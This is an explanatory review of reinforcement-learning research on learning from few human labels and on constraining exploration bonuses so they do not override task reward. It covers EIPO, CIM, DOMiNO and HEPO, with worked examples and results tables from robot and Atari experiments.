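*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses only a few human judgements, because they take effort to collect. The method labels short stretches of behaviour good, neutral or bad, 40 in most tasks. It then scores every other state between 0 and 2 by its distance on METRA's map to the nearest label of each kind. For example, a state that coincides with a good label and is 2 units from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one scores 1.80. If the distances to the good and bad labels were swapped, it would score 0.20. This assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable, which is a poor assumption in places such as the edge of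 a cliff.

| Ant task | METRA | Luan and colleagues | Hand-designed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Avoid hazardous holes | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

*Safe floor squares visited minus unsafe ones, averaged over five runs.*

In the first task, forty labels come close to a hand-designed score, but with ten the score falls to 801 and varies widely between runs. In the last task, the labels do not improve the result by this measure. Most of the floor there is safe, so an agent can score well while still walking into the holes.

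The labels also came from a script that knew which areas were off limits, not from people. Random errors near the boundaries caused only a modest loss when Luan and colleagues tried them, but people can also disagree or change their minds. So far, the result shows that a few dozen examples of a rule can guide an agent. That is promising, but learning a rule this way is easier than learning what someone wants.

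### When the prior stops the robot moving

If $\alpha$ is zero, the agent earns nothing for a step into a disapproved state, however far it moves. When Yang and colleagues used this setting to teach a four-legged robot not to flip, it flipped in less than 20% of cases but nearly always stayed close to where it started. When they raised $\alpha$ to 0.1, the robot covered much more ground and stopped flipping altogether. The milder prior may have prevented flips better because a robot that earns a little for clumsy attempts can improve on them.

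METRA's own rewards cancel out over a round trip, but they may not once they are multiplied by a score. A robot that runs ten steps forwards upright earns 10, and if it then rolls ten steps back upside down with $\alpha=0$, it loses nothing. In a closed room it could repeat this forever, and even with $\alpha=0.1$ it would lose only 1 on each return. On open ground, running straight ahead earns more reward, which may be why the problem doesn't appear in the experiments.

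Combining requests is harder still. Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to avoid flipping and to keep out of the area on the right, and gave full reward only when it did both. It stopped flipping but ignored the second request. They found that an agent given several requests at once may satisfy just one, or ignore them all and not move.

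## How can an exploration bonus be kept from overriding the task?

Many designers add an intrinsic reward to the task reward as a bonus, because an agent that never comes across the task reward can't learn from it. The agent may then pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. The main remedy since 2022 has been a constraint that lets the agent pursue the bonus only while it does the task as well as some reference agent. This works fairly well when the reference agent is competent, but it offers little protection when the reference agent is poor and none when there is no task reward.

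### When wandering pays better than finishing

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. On one side is a door, and going through it pays 1 and ends the episode. On the other is a one-way corridor 20 steps long, with a bonus of 0.1 for each step. Without the bonus, the best policy is to take the door. With the bonus and no discounting, the corridor pays 2 and the door still pays 1, so the agent wanders and never finishes. (If it could get back to the door in time, it would wander first and finish at the last moment, which does no harm unless speed matters.)

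Discounting can hide the problem. At $\gamma=0.9$ the corridor is worth 0.88 and the agent takes the door, but for any $\gamma$ above about 0.92 it wanders. A designer can also multiply the bonus by a weight $\lambda$, and here any weight below 0.5 is small enough. But the designer has to know what both routes yield to choose that weight, and if it is too small, the agent won't explore enough.

If the bonus fades as the agent learns, the bias it introduces should eventually disappear, but by then the agent may have settled into a habit or run out of training time.

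Another solution is to design a bonus that can't change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move. The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so every route adds the same total over an episode. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tried this on 29 simulated robot tasks and found that it did no better than the task reward alone. They conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice, but their result doesn't contradict it, because the guarantee concerns which policy is best, not how easily an agent can find it.

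### Exploring without giving up task reward

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, kept the ordinary bonus and restricted the policy instead. Writing $J_T$ for the expected task return and $J_B$ for the expected return from the bonus, their method, EIPO, solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_T(\pi)+J_B(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_T(\pi').$$

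The agent may collect any amount of bonus, provided that it earns as much task reward as the best task-only policy. At the fork, only choosing the door satisfies this constraint. Taken literally, the constraint lets the bonus only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. But the best possible task return is unknown during training, so the constraint uses the return of the agent's current task-only policy instead. While that policy is still bad, the agent has plenty of room to explore.

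To enforce the constraint, Chen and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, which acts as a price on falling short:

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;J_T(\pi)+J_B(\pi)+\mu\big(J_T(\pi)-\max_{\pi'}J_T(\pi')\big).$$

For the policy that pursues both rewards, this amounts to receiving $(1+\mu)r_T+r_B$ at each step. After each comparison with the task-only policy, the multiplier changes by

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\beta\,\big(J_T(\pi_{\text{mixed}})-J_T(\pi_{\text{task}})\big),$$

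where $\beta$ is a step size. At the fork, the door is now worth $1+\mu$ and the corridor is still worth 2. Suppose $\mu$ starts at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. As long as the mixed policy wanders while the task-only policy takes the door, the gap is $-1$ and $\mu$ rises by 0.1 per update. After six updates it reaches 1.1, and the mixed policy switches to the door. If the mixed policy later outperforms the task-only one, $\mu$ falls and the bonus regains influence.

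Running both policies all the time would double the experience needed, so they take turns:

1. The task-only policy acts, and the mixed policy learns from what happens.
2. When this stops improving the mixed policy's score relative to the task-only policy's, the method updates $\mu$ and swaps their roles.
3. The mixed policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from what happens.
4. When the task-only policy stops catching up, the roles swap back.

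In the third step, the task-only policy can learn from rewards it would never have found alone, which raises the standard for the mixed policy. A policy can learn reliably from another's experience only if the two would make similar choices, so the method limits how much they can diverge in each update. Swapping roles after every round of training gave worse results, probably because neither policy had time to improve.

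### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested agents on a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new positions each episode. The dots kept producing a novelty bonus, much like a noisy television. An agent with a fixed bonus weight got distracted and did worse than one with no bonus. The constrained agent did best. Its multiplier fell for the first half-million steps, while the agent was searching, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the reward.

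The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game and about 49 million frames per run in most games. The bonus was RND, which rewards unfamiliar observations. Chen and colleagues compared methods by the chance that a run of one scores higher than a run of the other. The ordinary RND agent had a 49% chance of outscoring the task-only agent, so the bonus gave no advantage by this measure. The constrained agent had a 65% chance of outscoring the task-only agent and a 59% chance of outscoring an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule.

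| Game | Task reward only | RND bonus added | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 47,267 | 66,954 | 48,329 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |

*Average scores.*

The method worked best in the first three games, where it kept the bonus when it helped and suppressed it when it hurt. In the last two, it lost most or all of a real benefit from the bonus. Chen and colleagues describe the constrained agent as matching or beating the task-only agent in every game, but its average score is lower in about a dozen, mostly by small margins that could be chance.

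In the 30 games where RND beat the task-only agent, the constrained agent scored on average 436 times as much as the task-only agent, and the RND agent 385 times. These averages come almost entirely from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task-only agent scored practically nothing. The median ratios are more informative, at 1.13 for the constrained agent and 1.22 for RND. By that measure, the constraint preserved a little over half of the bonus's benefit in the games where it was useful. The comparison somewhat favours RND, because some of the 30 games will be ones where it won by luck.

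Two other comparisons suggest that the constraint itself matters. A baseline that kept the two policies similar without the constraint scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers also tried five bonus weights for RND in six games, and no single weight helped consistently. The best weight may change during training, as the multiplier does.

The constraint can't fully switch off a bad bonus, because the multiplier reduces the bonus's weight relative to the task reward to $1/(1+\mu)$, which never reaches zero. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM, a bonus for prediction errors, the gains were less consistent. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes when the player dies, so ICM rewards dying. The constraint reduced the damage there, but the agent still performed poorly in *Enduro*, a racing game.

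### A threshold that rises with success

Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, short for Constrained Intrinsic Motivation, dispensed with the second policy. Their agent maximises the bonus subject to a minimum task return $R$, which they set to twice the return in the previous batch of experience. The multiplier and the agent's reward are

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,(J_T-R),\qquad r=r_T+\frac{r_B}{\max(\mu,1)},$$

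where $\eta$ is the step size. With their default of $\eta=1$, a run might go like this:

| Batch | Success rate | Threshold | Multiplier | Weight on bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

The bonus keeps its full weight until the agent has found the task reward and stopped improving quickly. After that, its weight shrinks towards zero. The threshold works as an automatic schedule for withdrawing the bonus rather than as a standard the agent can meet, since a 160% success rate is impossible. One weakness is that the schedule doesn't reverse if the agent forgets the task. When success returns to zero, the threshold soon does too, and the bonus's weight stays where it was, so the agent doesn't regain its motivation to explore.

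The bonus rewards the agent for spreading its visits over as many different states as possible, comparing states only by features relevant to the task. For the simulated ant, which has to run forwards, these features are its forward position and forward speed. For a humanoid that has to stand up, the designers reduced 376 readings to height and upward speed.

Zheng, Ma and Wang tested agents on five tasks that give a reward only for success, with five runs each. An agent with the task reward alone learned none of them. In the two small tasks, their agent reached success rates of 80% at finding a target in four rooms and 100% at swinging up a pendulum, while RND failed both. It was also the only agent to solve all three larger tasks consistently: running 20 metres as a half-cheetah, running 10 metres as an ant, and standing up as a humanoid.

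The small tasks test the constraint more fairly because the bonus used the full state and the designers gave no hint about direction. In the larger tasks, the hint almost specifies what the agent should do. When Zheng, Ma and Wang added the same hint and the multiplier to rival bonuses, most improved, particularly on the half-cheetah. On the ant, ICM still explored too poorly to find the task reward, so the multiplier had no reward to act on. Removing the multiplier from their own agent made it perform worse in both small and large tasks.

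### Different ways of doing the same task

A designer might want several good solutions to a task, for instance so that a robot with a damaged leg can switch to another gait. The usual approach adds a novelty reward to the task reward with a fixed weight. Suppose a robot can walk normally, for a task return of 100 and a novelty of 0, walk with high knees for 95 and 5, or roll on the floor for 20 and 10. The high-kneed walk has the highest weighted sum if the weight on novelty is between 1 and 15. If the designer measures novelty in units a tenth of the size, that range becomes 0.1 to 1.5. Choosing the most novel policy among those with at least 90% of the best task return selects the high-kneed walk in either unit.

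Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use a rule of this kind. They train a set of policies to be as different from one another as possible, subject to

$$J_T(\pi_i)\ge c\,J_T^*\quad\text{for every policy }\pi_i,$$

where $c$ is a fraction such as 0.9. The first policy receives only the task reward, and its return serves as the estimate of the best possible return $J_T^*$. Each of the others has its own multiplier, which puts more weight on the task when that policy falls below the threshold and more on diversity when it is above.

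Two policies count as different if their average features, such as joint positions and speeds, are far apart. Each policy earns a reward for moving away from its nearest neighbour. In one version, Zahavy and colleagues multiply this reward by $1-(\ell/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell$ is the distance to that neighbour and $\ell_0$ is the spacing they want. The factor is 0.875 at half that spacing, 0 at that spacing and $-7$ at twice it, so the reward stops pushing policies apart once they are different enough, which lets them improve at the task.

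A simulated walker rewarded for standing tall learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either leg with the other held forwards or backwards, to spread its legs and to stamp. If the reward were for forward speed, a motionless pose would fail the performance constraint however distinctive it was. Such a constraint is therefore another way to prevent the static poses of earlier skill-discovery agents, if the task involves moving. Zahavy and colleagues did not test their method against other researchers' methods and don't claim that it is better.

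The earlier *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2020) puts the constraint on novelty instead. Its agents maximise the task reward subject to a minimum novelty, defined as the average difference between the actions that a new policy and its most similar predecessor would take in the same states. In the most successful version, the episode ends if the agent behaves too much like an earlier one. This discourages copying only if the agent would gain reward by continuing, since an agent that loses reward at every step does better when the episode ends early.

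They trained ten ordinary policies on each of three simulated bodies, then ten new ones in sequence, each of which had to differ from all the policies before it:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,292 | 2,196 | 1,127 |
| Weighted sum | 1,253 (6 of 10) | 1,992 (3 of 10) | 1,091 (3 of 10) |
| Novelty constraint | 2,536 (10 of 10) | 2,282 (6 of 10) | 1,875 (9 of 10) |

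*Average task reward. In brackets, the number of policies that beat the median ordinary policy at some point in training.*

The constraint did better than the weighted sum on all three bodies, although a better-chosen weight might have narrowed the gap. On the hopper, it nearly doubled the reward of ordinary training. Hoppers trained the ordinary way tended to learn the same mediocre behavior, one long jump that ended the episode, and the constraint forced later agents to try something else. As Sun and colleagues demanded more novelty, performance eventually fell because few good policies were different enough.

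A designer who can't accept a drop in performance needs a constraint on task return, which limits how bad the policies can be. A constraint on novelty only limits how similar they can be, and maximising the task reward doesn't guarantee any particular level of reward.

### A reference agent that can't do the task

The 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, two of whom had worked on EIPO, shows how much depends on the reference policy. It used 29 tasks, nine involving walking, flying or handling objects and 20 involving two robot hands. Each had a simple task reward, such as 1 for success, and a detailed "heuristic" reward that experts had written to guide learning. The heuristic reward replaced the exploration bonus, so the study tests the constraint rather than curiosity.

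EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but no better than training on the heuristic alone. Its constraint requires the agent to match a task-only policy, and in many of these tasks that policy was bad. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the reference to a policy trained only on the heuristic:

$$\max_\pi\;J_T(\pi)+J_H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T(\pi)\ge J_T(\pi_H).$$

The new method, HEPO, has each of its two policies gather half the experience in every round instead of taking turns. It had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic-only agent. In a few of the tasks, HEPO was also tested with the earlier task-only reference, and its performance dropped, sometimes below that of the heuristic-only agent.

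In a test of HEPO, twelve graduate students wrote heuristics for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO typically scored 0.94 with the students' heuristics, while training on those heuristics alone scored 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the performance of an agent trained on the experts' heuristic. Two students had got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

This doesn't make the bonus-only policy a better reference in general. A well-written heuristic leads an agent roughly towards the task, but pure curiosity may lead it anywhere. At the fork, an agent trained only on the bonus takes the corridor and earns no task reward, so requiring another agent to do at least as well rules out nothing. Lee and colleagues report that HEPO also works with exploration bonuses in hard games, but the main comparison includes no such bonuses. There appears to be no comparable test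 from 2026.

### When the target is wrong or missing

If the estimate of the best task return is too low, the agent can lose task reward without violating the constraint. Suppose the task-only agent at the fork has learned to find the door in only 30% of episodes. A mixed policy can then satisfy the constraint by taking the door 30% of the time and the corridor 70% of the time. Its total is 1.7 instead of 1, but it gives up most of the task reward. EIPO can correct this as the task-only policy learns from the mixed policy's experience, but only if that experience includes the door. Zahavy and colleagues tried using the best return of any policy in the set as the estimate, but this made little difference because the task-only policy was usually the best.

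Overestimating the best return causes the opposite problem. If the best possible return is 100 but a lucky run suggests 120, a 90% requirement sets the threshold at 108. No policy can reach it, so the multiplier keeps rising until the bonus or the diversity reward has almost no effect. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the best return can also fail when returns are negative. If the best return is $-100$, then 90% of it is $-90$, which is higher than any policy can achieve. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) describes the near-optimality rule in DOMiNO as assuming a positive return.

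Without a task reward, every policy has a task return of zero and so satisfies the constraints on task return. EIPO's multiplier stays at its initial value and CIM's bonus keeps its full weight, so both agents maximise the bonus. DOMiNO maximises diversity alone, and its policies could again differ only in their poses. None of these methods can then prevent the standstill or random movement that an intrinsic reward produces by itself.

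An agent can't learn from a task reward it never finds. In the Atari experiments, every method scored zero in *Adventure*, and none scored above zero in *Pitfall*. The constraint on task return had no effect in these games because the task-only policy earned no positive return to preserve.
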